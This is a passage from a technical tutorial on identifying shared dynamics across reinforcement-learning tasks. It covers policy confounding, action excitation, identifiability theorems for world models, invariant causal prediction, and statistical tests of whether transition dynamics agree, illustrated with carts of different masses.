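Like the speedometer example, every data set leaves some questions open because their answers made no difference to what was recorded. Suppose a laboratory has a single cart, of mass 1. The equation v' = 0.95v + 0.1a + noise may fit its data very well, but the factor 0.1 could stand for 0.1/m, 0.1/m² or a constant unrelated to mass, since all three equal 0.1 when m = 1. The drag factor of 0.95 would change on ice, but data from one dry track cannot show this.

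For a second cart, of mass 2, the effect of a full push falls to 0.05. This rules out the constant and also 0.1/m², which would give 0.025, but not the straight line 0.15 − 0.05m. That formula is right for both carts but predicts that a push has no effect on a cart of mass 3, where the true effect is 0.033.

The tasks also have to break accidental correlations between variables. If the laboratory films the light cart in daylight and the heavy one under a yellow lamp, the colour of the lighting predicts the effect of a push as well as the mass does. Colour is then a spurious variable, and only data from a new combination, such as the light cart under the lamp, can show that it doesn't affect the motion.

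### When the policy hides the effect of actions

Varying the tasks is not enough if the actions within each task follow the state too closely. Consider a system with one state variable,

z' = 0.9z + a,

and suppose that all the data come from a controller that applies a = −0.5z. Substituting gives z' = 0.4z. A linear model z' = Az + Ba therefore fits every record perfectly as long as

A − 0.5B = 0.4.

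The true pair (0.9, 1) meets this condition, but so do (0.4, 0), in which actions have no effect, and (0, −0.8), in which they have the opposite effect. For z = 1 and an action of +1, the three models predict 1.9, 0.4 and −0.8. More data from the same controller would not help, and neither would noise in the transitions, because a is always exactly −0.5z. The dynamics are therefore not identifiable from such data. Dynamics are identifiable when ideal, unlimited data would leave only one possible model, up to harmless changes of coordinates, but here every pair on a line still fits.

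Random variation in the action removes the ambiguity. Let a = −0.5z + σe, where e is random with mean 0 and variance 1 and does not depend on z. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the mean squared error of a model (A, B) is then

(A − 0.5B − 0.4)² · E[z²] + (B − 1)²σ².

Both terms are zero only for the true pair, but when σ is small, the penalty for a wrong pair is also small. With σ = 0.1, the model in which actions do nothing has an excess error of 0.01. If a planner then tries actions that deviate from −0.5z with a standard deviation of 1, that model's excess error rises to 1.

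Control engineers call a related requirement persistent excitation. A sequence of inputs is persistently exciting of order L if the matrix whose columns are all its stretches of L consecutive values has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A constant push achieves only order 1, whereas a long enough sequence of independent random pushes achieves any order. Varied inputs are not enough when the data come from a controller that reacts to the state. Noise in the transitions keeps −0.5z varying, but this does not help separate A from B. The useful variation is the part of the action that the state does not explain. Inverse-dynamics training, in which a network infers the action from consecutive observations, also works less well without this variation, because the network can then infer the action from the first observation alone.

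### Leaving out the action

Some models predict the next state from the current state only. What they learn is an average over the policy:

P(z'|z) = Σ π(a|z) · T(z'|z,a), summing over actions a.

Suppose two tasks share the rule z' = 0.9z + a, but the controller applies a = −0.5z in one and a = −0.1z in the other. If the data omit the actions, the first task appears to follow z' = 0.4z and the second z' = 0.8z, so the shared dynamics look different. Omitting the actions can also hide a real difference. A task with z' = 0.9z + 0.5a and a controller that applies a = −z appears to follow z' = 0.4z, just like the first task, although its actions have only half the effect.

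Recording the actions and pooling the two tasks solves the first problem. The data then impose two conditions, A − 0.5B = 0.4 and A − 0.1B = 0.8, whose only common solution is the true pair (0.9, 1). Differences between policies can therefore replace random actions, but only if the tasks share the same dynamics. If the second task had followed z' = 0.9z + 0.5a, its condition would have been A − 0.1B = 0.85, and the pair (0.9625, 1.125) would have fitted the data from both tasks exactly but been wrong for each. The two conditions are lines with different slopes, which always cross, so these data cannot refute the claim that the tasks share a linear rule. Testing that claim requires random variation in the actions within each task.

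### Habits in trained agents

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, introduced the term policy confounding for spurious correlations that an agent's own policy creates. Their definition concerns a representation Φ(s) that keeps some of the state variables and drops the rest. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action, either the reward or the distribution of the next representation depends on how Φ(s) came to have its value. For the distribution, this means

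P^π(Φ(s')|Φ(s),a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s')|do(Φ(s)),a),

where "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) by intervention and allows every state compatible with it, including states that π never visits.

Their main example is a maze with two goals. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which goal gives a reward of +1; the other gives −1. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned the shortest path for each colour, it no longer needs to, because the paths do not overlap and it can infer the signal from its location. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a method that learns only from data collected by the current policy, and then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agents from one path to the other. Their returns fell because they could no longer choose the right goal.

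All the remedies tested broaden the data. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, coped with the ice when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored only the latest 10,000, almost all from similar policies, its performance fell after it settled on a path. Keeping 10% of its actions random restored its performance even with the smaller store. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in this maze.

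Random actions were not enough in another of their environments, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other. The agent always starts near the key during training, so it would need a long run of wrong moves to reach the door without the key. In the test, it starts near the door. Varying the starting state would supply the missing experience directly, and this matters as much for learning dynamics as varying the actions.

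Changes to the training method can help to a limited extent. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the average value for the current representation. The advantage contains a factor of 1 − P, where P is the probability of the state and action given the representation, so a state-action combination that accounts for 99% of cases gets a factor of 0.01 and one that accounts for 1% gets 0.99. In three small environments, agents trained with advantages coped with departures from their usual paths, while agents trained with plain action values did not. PPO normally uses advantages too, yet it failed on the ice, and Suau found that batch size and the method of normalising advantages can make a large difference. Weighting also cannot make up for combinations that never occur in the data.

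### A theorem on controlled world models

So far, the learner has been able to observe the state directly. If it sees only images, it must learn both what the state is and how actions change it. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which joint-embedding predictive architectures provably learn both. These popular world models predict an encoding of the next observation rather than its pixels.

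In their setting, a latent state z with d coordinates follows

z' = Az + Ba + ξ,

where A and B are matrices and ξ is Gaussian noise that does not depend on z or a. The learner observes x = g(z), where g is an unknown function that may be nonlinear but must be invertible. Under the behaviour policy, z and a are jointly Gaussian, and z has the distribution N(0, I) at every step, meaning that its coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder h and a predictor F minimise

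E‖h(x') − F(h(x), a)‖²

subject to the condition that the encodings also have the distribution N(0, I). Without a condition of this kind, an encoder that mapped every image to zero would allow perfect predictions.

Two quantities determine whether this works. The representation margin depends on R, the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, which is the predictable part of the next state. The eigenvalues of R give the fraction of variance that is predictable in different directions, and the margin is

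γ = λmin(R) − λmax(R)².

The square appears because nonlinear features are harder to predict. If 60% of a coordinate's variance is predictable, only 36% of its square's variance is. If the second coordinate is 50% predictable, then γ = 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, and both coordinates are easier to predict than any nonlinear feature. If the second coordinate is only 30% predictable, then γ = 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, and an encoder might do better by storing a nonlinear function of the first coordinate instead of the second coordinate.

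The action-excitation margin ρ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average covariance of the action given the state. It measures how much the action varies, independently of the state, in the direction where it varies least. In the example with z' = 0.9z + a, ρ is σ².

The theorem states that if γ and ρ are both positive, and the predictor is continuous and flexible enough to represent the best prediction, then every pair that minimises the loss satisfies

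h(g(z)) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa for all y and a,

where Q is an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The encoder thus recovers the state up to rotation, and the predictor gives the correct average next state for every action, including actions that are rare in the data.

For the proof, note that squared loss rewards an encoder whose next value is easy to predict. Let τ be the part of the encoder's total variance d that comes from linear functions of z. The predictable variance is at most

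tr(R) − γ(d − τ),

where tr(R) is the predictable variance of the true state. If γ is positive, any nonlinear part lowers this bound, so the best encoder is linear, and a linear map that takes N(0, I) to N(0, I) must be orthogonal. The best predictor then follows from the dynamics. Because ρ is positive, Gaussian actions can fall anywhere, and continuity extends the result to every state and action.

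A rotation is harmless for planning, but it can hide which mechanisms the tasks share. If the latent state consists of position and velocity, rotating it by 45 degrees makes each coordinate a mixture of the two. The mass then affects both coordinates, so it is no longer apparent that light and heavy carts share the mechanism for position. Models trained separately on tasks with identical dynamics may also learn different rotations and hence different matrices QAQᵀ.

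When training doesn't reach the minimum loss, the errors depend on the size of the margins. If the encoder's loss is a small amount Δ above the minimum, the mean squared distance between its output and a rotated copy of the state is at most a constant times Δ/γ. The bound on prediction error under the behaviour policy contains the same factor of 1/γ, plus a term for the predictor's own error.

Errors for other actions can be much larger. For every δ > 0, Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose excess error is δ under the behaviour policy but δ/ρ when actions keep the same mean in each state but have unit variance around it. They add an error in the direction where the recorded actions vary least. If exploration noise has standard deviation σ, the error grows by a factor of 1/σ², which is 4 for σ = 0.5 and 100 for σ = 0.1. With no noise and a policy a = Kz, the data determine only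 the sum A + BK, as in the earlier example where A − 0.5B = 0.4. The construction shows how wrong an apparently accurate predictor can be, but a trained predictor's error may be smaller.

The experiments used states, actions and observations with two coordinates each, four nonlinear observation functions, and 100,000 transitions per run. In one set, the actions were fully random and one direction was always 60% predictable, while the predictability of the other rose from 10% to 60%. As it rose, errors in both the state and the transitions fell. The errors changed smoothly where the margin γ crosses zero, at 36%, so a positive margin is sufficient for recovery but doesn't mark a sharp boundary. Another set of experiments raised σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of actions the same. At σ = 0, the model recovered the state but predicted well only for the actions the policy took.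 A planner that chose among 210 action sequences ended far from its goals when σ was low and almost exactly on them when σ was high.

### How far the theorem is from practice

The theorem assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian states and actions, observations that reveal the full state, and unlimited data. It covers only the average next state. It also concerns only one environment, so it cannot establish that anything is the same across tasks.

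The theorem's condition on noise fails in deterministic environments, where the next state is fully predictable, so R is the identity matrix and γ = 1 − 1² = 0. Many simulators are deterministic, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Unequal noise can also violate the condition. If one direction is 95% predictable, all the others must be more than 90.25% predictable.

An experiment with a related method suggests that this matters in practice. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) learned latent dynamics for 71 chaotic systems without actions, using observations that mixed the state variables nonlinearly. They then measured how well the true states could be reconstructed linearly from the learned ones. For a neural network model, the median R² rose from about 0.8 without noise in the dynamics to 0.98 at the highest noise level, because noise adds variation in directions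 that the deterministic system leaves unexplored. However, adding noise to a simulator also makes long-range prediction harder.

The condition on actions applies more widely, since the same ambiguity arises even when the learner sees the state. If anything, the condition is too weak for nonlinear systems. In the Gaussian setting, actions vary equally in every state, but a real agent may vary its actions at low speeds and never at high ones. The average variation is then positive, even though the effect of a push at high speed remains unknown.

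Schmidt and colleagues collected data for control tasks in a way that covers both states and actions. They used only random policies, with 2,000 episodes of 100 steps per environment. Their cartpole episodes began at any pole angle, with cart velocities up to 5 metres per second in either direction. For cartpole and a pendulum, they drew the pushes from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each value is close to the last, so pushes tend to persist, whereas independent pushes largely cancel out. For the cart of mass 1, independent pushes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 produce velocities with a standard deviation of only 0.18, excluding noise, but a full push held for 20 steps takes the cart from rest to a velocity of 1.3. From the data Schmidt and colleagues collected, their model learned to control the pendulum and a two-jointed arm from images but failed on cartpole, so broad random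 data do not guarantee success.

### What many environments can identify

*Meta-iLaD* develops theory for learning from several environments. It assumes that an m-dimensional latent state evolves deterministically as a function of the current state and a d-dimensional task parameter. The learner receives a few example sequences from each environment instead of a label, and an encoder infers the task parameter from them. The model then has to predict a different sequence from the same environment.

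Its theorem on the task parameter requires at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of coordinates in the parameter. The model describes each coordinate by the mean and variance of a Gaussian, which gives 2d numbers, and the environments must differ from a reference environment in 2d independent ways. The parameter is then identifiable up to the order, scale and origin of its coordinates. A second theorem requires 2m + 1 environments for a latent state with m coordinates, which is identifiable up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. Together, the two results identify the dynamics function up to the same changes. A cart with position, velocity and unknown mass would need at least three environments for the mass and five for the state. These changes of coordinates do not mix position with velocity, as a rotation would, so one can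 still ask which mechanism the mass affects.

The theorem also requires that different starting states and parameters always produce different sequences. An unpushed cart at rest violates this because it produces the same sequence whatever its mass. The model has no actions, which limits its use in reinforcement learning. In its cartpole experiment, the force on the cart is a constant that differs between environments, so the force serves as the task parameter.

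The guarantee for the state assumes that, given the previous state and the example sequences, the coordinates of the next state vary independently, each with a smooth probability density. This assumption fits the rest of the model poorly. The transitions are deterministic once the parameter is fixed, so all the variation in the next state comes from uncertainty about the parameter. If the parameter is a single mass, for example, uncertainty about it cannot make position and velocity vary independently.

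The method still worked well in simulation. On image sequences of a pendulum, a cartpole and a double pendulum, the inferred parameters had correlations of at least 0.97 with the true ones, even for values outside the training range. Results from IDF, a rival method that uses environment labels, show why recovering the state is not enough. On the pendulum, the states IDF inferred from the whole sequence had a correlation of 0.98 with the true states, but its correlation with the task parameters was close to zero. When it had to predict from the first few frames, its error was about 35 times that of *Meta-iLaD*.

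The evidence from real data is weaker. On recordings of five people walking, the prediction error was four times larger for a person left out of training than for the people in the training set, though still lower than the other methods' error. If each person is one environment, four training environments meet the required counts only for a single parameter and a single state variable, and walking surely involves more. The method also needs several sequences from each environment, which can be hard to collect, for example from patients under identical clinical conditions.

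An agent may not need to recover the whole state. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) study when data can be used to separate the latent variables relevant to a task from the rest. Their "tasks" are observed labels that depend on actions at several time steps, such as the activities of players in a sports video. They prove that a model that only fits the data will use at least as many variables for each task as are relevant, and possibly more. If a penalty also keeps the number of links between variables and tasks from exceeding the true number, the variables the model selects are an invertible function of only the relevant ones.

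The result doesn't assume a particular form of dynamics or require interventions. It recovers the relevant variables only as a group, so a model could separate a cart from a fan in the background without separating the cart's position from its velocity. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and Zheng and colleagues name the lack of a finite-sample analysis as a limitation. Relevance also depends on the tasks in the data. If every training task rewards only speed, the cart's position is irrelevant and the penalty removes it, which leaves the agent unprepared for a task that requires stopping at a particular place. A variable can also be relevant to every task and still follow different dynamics in each.

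### Choosing tasks and actions

The training tasks should vary every factor that may differ in the tasks where the agent will eventually work, such as mass, drag and lighting, as well as the starting states. The factors should also vary independently. If all the heavy carts run on ice, we cannot tell from the data whether the load or the ice reduced the drag. A full grid with three values for each of three factors takes 27 tasks, but drawing each factor independently at random also removes the correlations between them, usually with fewer tasks.

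There must be more tasks than the model could fit just by adjusting its free parameters. A straight line can match 0.1/m at two masses, so the cart needs a third. The task counts in *Meta-iLaD* are a useful minimum when the state or the task parameter is hidden, but the paper assumes unlimited data from environments that differ in the right ways, so it is sensible to have many more tasks than that. Within each task, extra data soon help less, because halving an error takes four times as many transitions.

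How much to randomize the actions depends on the budget and on what is safe. In a linear model, the standard error of an action's estimated effect is s/(σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the transition noise, σ is the standard deviation of the random part of the action, and n is the number of transitions. With s = 0.05, measuring the light cart's response to within 10% takes 25/σ² transitions, which is 100 for σ = 0.5 and 2,500 for σ = 0.1. If an action has several components, σ refers to the one that varies least. The log must contain the action that the agent executed. If a program randomly replaces a fifth of the actions but logs the intended ones, every logged action still satisfies a = −0.5z, and the randomness only adds noise.

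Plausible models should disagree about the held-out task. After training on masses 1 and 2, a cart of mass 1.5 is a weak test, because 0.1/m and the straight line through the two training effects predict effects of 0.067 and 0.075. Telling them apart by two standard errors takes about 144 random full pushes. At mass 3 the predictions are 0.033 and 0, and 9 pushes are enough. If the agent will face new combinations of factors, the test should include one, such as a heavy cart on a dry track when most heavy carts in training ran on ice. The laboratory should choose the held-out task before training and exclude all of its data from training, since a random sample of transitions from the training tasks tests only whether the model fits those tasks. Pushes on the held-out cart should also be random, because under a fixed controller a model with the wrong drag and the wrong response to a push can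 still predict every step correctly if the two errors cancel.

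## Testing whether the dynamics are the same across tasks

If the state variables are visible, the simplest test is to fit the same kind of next-state model in each task and compare the results. Suppose the laboratory records 100 random full pushes, each +1 or −1, on the cart of mass 1 and another 100 on the cart of mass 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. For each cart it fits

v' = b·v + c·a + noise

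by least squares. The estimates of c are 0.10 for the light cart and 0.05 for the heavy one, each with a standard error of 0.005. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.005, or about 0.007. The two estimates are therefore about 7 standard errors apart, and the laboratory can reject the hypothesis that a push has the same effect in both tasks. The estimate of b is 0.95 for both carts. (Real estimates would scatter a little around these values.)

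The carts respond differently to a push but apparently have the same drag, so the laboratory revises the model by replacing a with u = a/m and fits it again. The coefficient on u is now 0.10 for both carts. The heavy cart's standard error doubles to 0.01 because u varies only half as much as a.

Two tasks with equal coefficients can still have different dynamics, because the transition function also includes the noise. On a rough track the noise might have a standard deviation of 0.1, which would leave b and c unchanged but make the next velocity less certain. An F-test on the ratio of the residual variances can detect this difference. Plotting the residuals against each input can also show whether the model has the wrong form, which can make identical dynamics look different. For example, if drag grows with the square of the speed, a linear model will fit different values of b to slow and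 fast carts.

With ten tasks, comparing each task with the other nine on b, c and the residual variance takes 30 tests. If all the tasks were identical and the tests independent, testing at the 5% level would give a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 30, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 3.1. The carts' difference of 7 standard errors is still well above it.

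A revision made after looking at the data needs new data to test it. With only two masses, the laboratory cannot distinguish a dependence on 1/m from a linear dependence on m, so the agreement on u is a hypothesis until data from a cart of a third mass confirm it. If those data don't fit, the laboratory revises the inputs again and needs another cart for the next test.

Two assumptions should be checked before comparing dynamics across tasks. The first is the Markov assumption. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for testing it, because without prior knowledge it is often unclear whether a data set satisfies it. Suppose each push on a cart takes effect one step late. In a model that omits the previous push, random pushes seem to have no immediate effect, while pushes held for many steps seem to have a strong one. Two identical carts would then look different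 if one controller pushed at random and the other held each push. Adding the previous push to the state solves the problem. If no fixed number of earlier observations is enough, the task is partially observable and needs other methods. The second assumption is that the dynamics stay constant within each task. If a bearing wears out during the recording, a difference between two carts may only reflect when the laboratory recorded them.

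### Invariant causal prediction

The laboratory could guess that mass mattered. With many candidate inputs and no obvious guess, it needs a systematic search. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed one that uses data from several environments, which here are tasks. The idea is that if nobody interferes with the target variable itself, its distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change. The method, invariant causal prediction or ICP, has three steps:

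1. Choose a target, such as the next velocity, and a list of candidate inputs.
2. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty one, test whether the same regression on that subset holds in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same residual distribution.
3. Return the inputs that appear in every subset the test did not reject.

Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test for linear models. The first fits a regression on all environments but one, uses it to predict the data from the remaining one, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. It repeats this for each environment, with a Bonferroni correction. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals in each environment have the same mean and variance as those in the rest.

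For the carts, let the target be v' and the candidates v, u and h, where h is the reading of an ammeter on the motor. The reading equals the motor command a plus measurement noise of variance 0.25, and it does not affect the motion. With enough data, the test rejects every subset that omits v or u. Any subset without v leaves the effect of velocity in the residuals, and velocity varies more on the light cart. The subset {v} leaves the effect of the push in the residuals, whose variance is 0.0125 on the light cart and 0.005 on the heavy one. The subset {v, h} gives h a coefficient of 0.08 on one cart and 0.04 on the other. The test accepts {v, u} and {v, u, h}, where h gets a coefficient of zero on both carts. Their intersection is {v, u}, the correct set.

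If the test has level α, the guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α,

where Ŝ is the set that ICP returns and S* is the set of direct causes. The proof takes one line. Whenever the test accepts S*, the intersection lies inside S*, and the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. For the same reason, ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets, since only the test of S* has to be right. This helps with reinforcement learning data too. Peters and colleagues assume independent observations, which successive transitions are not. But if the state is Markov, the residuals for the true set are fresh noise at every step, so in long records the one test that matters stays approximately valid.

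The guarantee covers only false inclusions. ICP can still miss direct causes, and does when the environments differ too little. Suppose the laboratory pushes the light cart at half strength. Then u is ±0.5 on both carts, their velocities have the same distribution, and even the empty subset passes the test. The intersection is therefore empty, and ICP identifies no influences on v'. With a single environment, the result is always empty, apart from test errors. With ideal data, adding environments can enlarge the identified set but never shrink it.

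For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the direct causes if there is a separate intervention on each variable other than the target that either fixes the variable at a value different from its usual mean or changes its noise. To show why the value must differ from the mean, they construct a case in which Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ equals −X₂ plus its own noise. Fixing either variable at its mean of zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty subset passes ICP's test. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a single well-placed intervention is enough for some causal graphs.

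The test may also reject every subset of the candidate inputs. This happens for the carts if the only candidates are v and a, because no linear relation between these variables is stable. Such a result suggests that an input is missing, the mechanism has changed or the model has the wrong form, so the laboratory goes back and revises the inputs.

The number of subsets for ICP to test doubles with each added candidate, from 1,024 for 10 candidates to more than a million for 20. Assuming at most three direct causes cuts the 20-candidate search to 1,351 subsets. A sparse regression such as the Lasso can also narrow the candidates beforehand. If this preselection keeps all the direct causes with probability 1 − α, the overall guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. The search can stop immediately if the empty subset passes the test.

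ICP also requires the data to be split into groups, called environments. The user may split the data by task, or by any variable that the target does not influence, such as the date. Splitting the carts' runs into "fast" and "slow" is not allowed, because it selects on the target and can make a stable mechanism look unstable. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) presents a method that does not need known environments and instead looks for relations that do not change over time.

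### Linear MISA

ICP finds the inputs for one target, but an agent has to decide which variables to include in its state. In their paper on block MDPs, Zhang and colleagues apply ICP recursively to choose these variables. Their algorithm, linear MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction), starts with the reward as the target. It adds the variables ICP selects to the state, makes each of them a target in turn, and stops when no new variables appear. With n observed variables, each call to ICP uses significance level α/n, so the chances of error add up to about α.

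Suppose that the cart earns a reward for being near a certain place. The first call returns the position x. The call for x' returns x and v, and the call for v' returns v and the action u. The search then stops with the state {x, v}. The reward's only direct cause is x, but x alone would not be enough, because two carts at the same place with different speeds will be in different places at the next step and earn different returns. The state therefore needs all the reward's ancestors (its causes, their causes and so on), so the CartPole state has to include both velocities.

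Zhang and colleagues prove that the rewards and transitions defined on the set of all ancestors are the same in every environment of the family. The proof relies on the set containing the causes of each of its members, so the ancestors' next values depend only on their current values and the action. The theorem also assumes that the environments differ only by interventions on variables outside this set.

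This assumption conflicts with the conditions under which ICP is guaranteed to find the ancestors. The guarantee requires interventions on every variable except the target, including other ancestors, but intervening on an ancestor's mechanism changes the dynamics that the tasks are supposed to share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ICP would still find the causal variables in that case, but the resulting state would no longer have the same dynamics in every environment. One way to avoid this conflict is to vary the ancestors through different starting states or policies, without changing their mechanisms. In the cart example, the different push sizes, u = ±1 and u = ±0.5, did this.

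The experiment on linear MISA has three variables:

x₁' = x₁ + ε₁, x₂' = x₂ + ε₂, x₃' = x₂ + ε₃.

Nothing depends on x₃, which is a noisy copy of the previous x₂. Zhang and colleagues trained on three environments that differed in their noise, and linear MISA selected x₁ and x₂. They tested two linear predictors in new environments where they set x₃ to various values. The predictor that used only x₁ and x₂ had no generalization error. The other, fitted by ordinary least squares on all three variables, gave x₃ a small weight by chance, and that predictor's error grew without limit as x₃ moved further from its usual range. For example, a weight of 0.01 shifts the prediction by 10 when x₃ is 1,000.

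The experiment demonstrates why it is better to remove a spurious variable than to give it a small weight, but it is an easy case, with linear dynamics and only eight subsets to search. Linear MISA also inherits ICP's one-sided guarantee. It rarely adds a variable that doesn't belong, but with too few environments it may leave out a velocity that the agent needs, and for planning that is usually the worse mistake. (A neural-network version drops the subset search and learns from images.)

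### Tests without a linear model

When the dynamics are nonlinear, there may be no coefficients to compare, but we can test more generally whether the distribution of the next state, given the state and action, is the same in two tasks. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) connects this to a test of conditional independence, which checks whether the task label still helps to predict the next state once we know the state and action.

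An ordinary two-sample test on whole transitions may reject only because the agents visited different states, even if the dynamics are the same. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) compares the long-run distributions of states, which can miss a real difference in dynamics. Under different constant pushes, the light and heavy carts can have identical long-run velocities, in which case this test could not tell them apart.

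With finitely many states and actions, transition counts are enough to test the dynamics. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) derives a chi-square test of whether estimated transition probabilities agree with a hypothesised set. One use is to check whether the next state depends on the current state.

Comparing dynamics is harder when states are continuous and have many dimensions, because data from two tasks almost never contain the same state and action. Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, turn the comparison into regression problems. Let X be the state and action, and Y the next state. Their method draws a random vector Z and a time t between 0 and 1, forms the mixture (1−t)Z + tY, and predicts Y − Z from the mixture, t and X. Flow matching, a technique for training generative models, uses the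 same regression. Under regularity conditions, the two tasks have the same distribution of Y given X exactly when the ideal predictor is the same function in both.

The test trains two networks on the pooled data. One predicts Y − Z, and the other estimates the probability p that the sample came from task 1. On data held out from training, the method multiplies their residuals:

(1 if from task 1, otherwise 0, minus p) × (Y − Z − its prediction).

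If the dynamics are the same, the task label gives no further information about Y, and this product averages zero at every input. If pushes have a stronger effect in task 1, the product has a nonzero average at some inputs. The method allows for differences in the states visited, because p already reflects them. It also works when the two networks learn fairly slowly, because only the product of their errors matters. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples.

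The theory requires independent samples and inputs with a continuous distribution. With discrete actions, one could run the test separately for each action. The tasks must also cover the same range of inputs, since no test can compare the dynamics at velocities that only one cart has reached. A kernel test in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) sets its threshold by repeatedly reassigning the pooled data to two groups at random. This procedure requires the inputs to have the same distribution in both tasks. The input distributions for the light and heavy carts differ even under the same random pushes, because the light cart reaches higher speeds.

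Knowing where the dynamics differ is often more useful than a single verdict for the whole state space. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, fit a function to each data set and reject equality at inputs where the two functions differ by more than their confidence bounds allow. With v and a as inputs, the difference between the carts' expected next velocities is 0.05a. The test would therefore reject equality for strong pushes but not for a = 0, which suggests that the carts differ in the motor's effect and not in drag. The method also handles data in which later samples depend on earlier ones, as they do in reinforcement learning.

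Massiani and colleagues emphasise that no useful test with a fixed false-alarm rate can detect every possible difference, because the dynamics might differ only in a tiny region that the data never reached. Their guarantees therefore assume that the functions are smooth in a specified sense. They estimate the thresholds by bootstrapping (repeated resampling), which is a heuristic, because the theoretical bounds contain quantities that are unknown in practice and tend to be too cautious.

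### Differences between individuals and over time

In medicine and other services, each person is effectively a separate task. In *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) separate two assumptions that most algorithms make together. Homogeneity means that the transition function is the same for every individual, and stationarity means that it is the same at every time. They apply their method to the Intern Health Study, in which an app sends prompts to first-year doctors in the United States. The state includes mood, sleep and step counts, and the action is whether to send a prompt. Doctors with different schedules may respond differently, and all of them may start to ignore the prompts over time.

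To test for a change at time k, Hu and colleagues fit one model to the whole period and separate models to the data before and after k. The statistic is the gain in log-likelihood from using two models instead of one. They take the largest gain over all values of k, except those near the ends, where one of the two models would have too little data. The threshold must be higher than for a test at a single time chosen in advance, because the largest of many gains is more likely to be high by chance.

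The method combines the test with clustering. Given each person's latest change point, it groups people whose recent data fit the same model, then uses the groups to look for change points again. Pooling data within a group makes small changes easier to detect. Members of a group need to match only in their recent data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the virus probably spread more slowly at first among people with priority for vaccines, and the difference shrank once others had been vaccinated.

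Some tests of stationarity examine something other than the transition function. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) test whether the optimal Q-function stays constant. They choose this function, which gives the expected return of each action in each state if the agent acts optimally afterwards, because it determines the optimal policy. The Q-function changes if the cart's reward switches from "go right" to "go left", even though the dynamics stay the same. If the reward is zero everywhere, the Q-function stays at zero however much the dynamics change. Li, Shi and colleagues leave a test of the transition and reward functions to later work. In the Intern Health Study, accounting for the changes they detected added about 100 steps a day per person on average in some medical specialties. Wang, Shi and Wu (2023), in *A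 Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making*, use a model-based approach to test whether transitions and rewards are constant.

An agent that is already acting needs a test it can repeat as data arrive without accumulating false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops such methods and applies them to a two-state chain whose probabilities of moving to state 1 may change at an unknown time. The theory does not require independent observations.

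### Why passing a test is not enough

The null hypothesis in all these tests is that the dynamics are equal. If a test doesn't reject it, the dynamics may be equal, or there may be too little data to detect a difference. With only four random pushes per cart, the difference between the light and heavy carts would be 1.4 standard errors, and the test would usually miss it. A researcher who wants to report invariance could therefore get that result by collecting less data.

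The first experiment has the same weakness. Both estimates of b were 0.95, but random pushes produce only low speeds, so the standard errors were about 0.015 for the light cart and 0.023 for the heavy one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to +0.05. The data are therefore consistent with the heavy cart being on ice, with a drag factor of 0.99, where a constant push would eventually produce five times the speed it would at 0.95.

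Very large data sets cause the opposite problem. The same push produces a response of 0.1 in a cart of mass 1 and 0.099 in a cart of mass 1.01. With 50,000 pushes on each cart, the difference exceeds three standard errors and the test rejects equality, although a difference this small hardly matters for most purposes.

An equivalence test is better because it tests whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some tolerance, and the data must provide enough evidence to reject it. At the 5% level, the laboratory can declare two coefficients equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between minus and plus the tolerance. With too little data, the interval is too wide for the laboratory to declare equivalence.

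The tolerance should come from the loss of value that the user can accept, and the user should fix it before seeing the results. The bound of Zhang and colleagues on the value error, γLD/(1−γ), with L again the sensitivity of the value to the state, gives the largest acceptable error D in the predicted next state:

D = (1−γ) × acceptable value error / (γL).

Suppose the laboratory has two carts that are both supposed to have mass 1, and wants to use one model for both in "go right". With γ = 0.9, always pushing right from a standstill has a value of 6.2, and L is 6.9. If the laboratory accepts an error of 10%, or 0.62, then D = 0.1 × 0.62/(0.9 × 6.9) = 0.01. The next velocity may differ by up to 0.01 between the carts. (For an agent that plans in the model, the tolerance should be half as large, since its loss can be double.)

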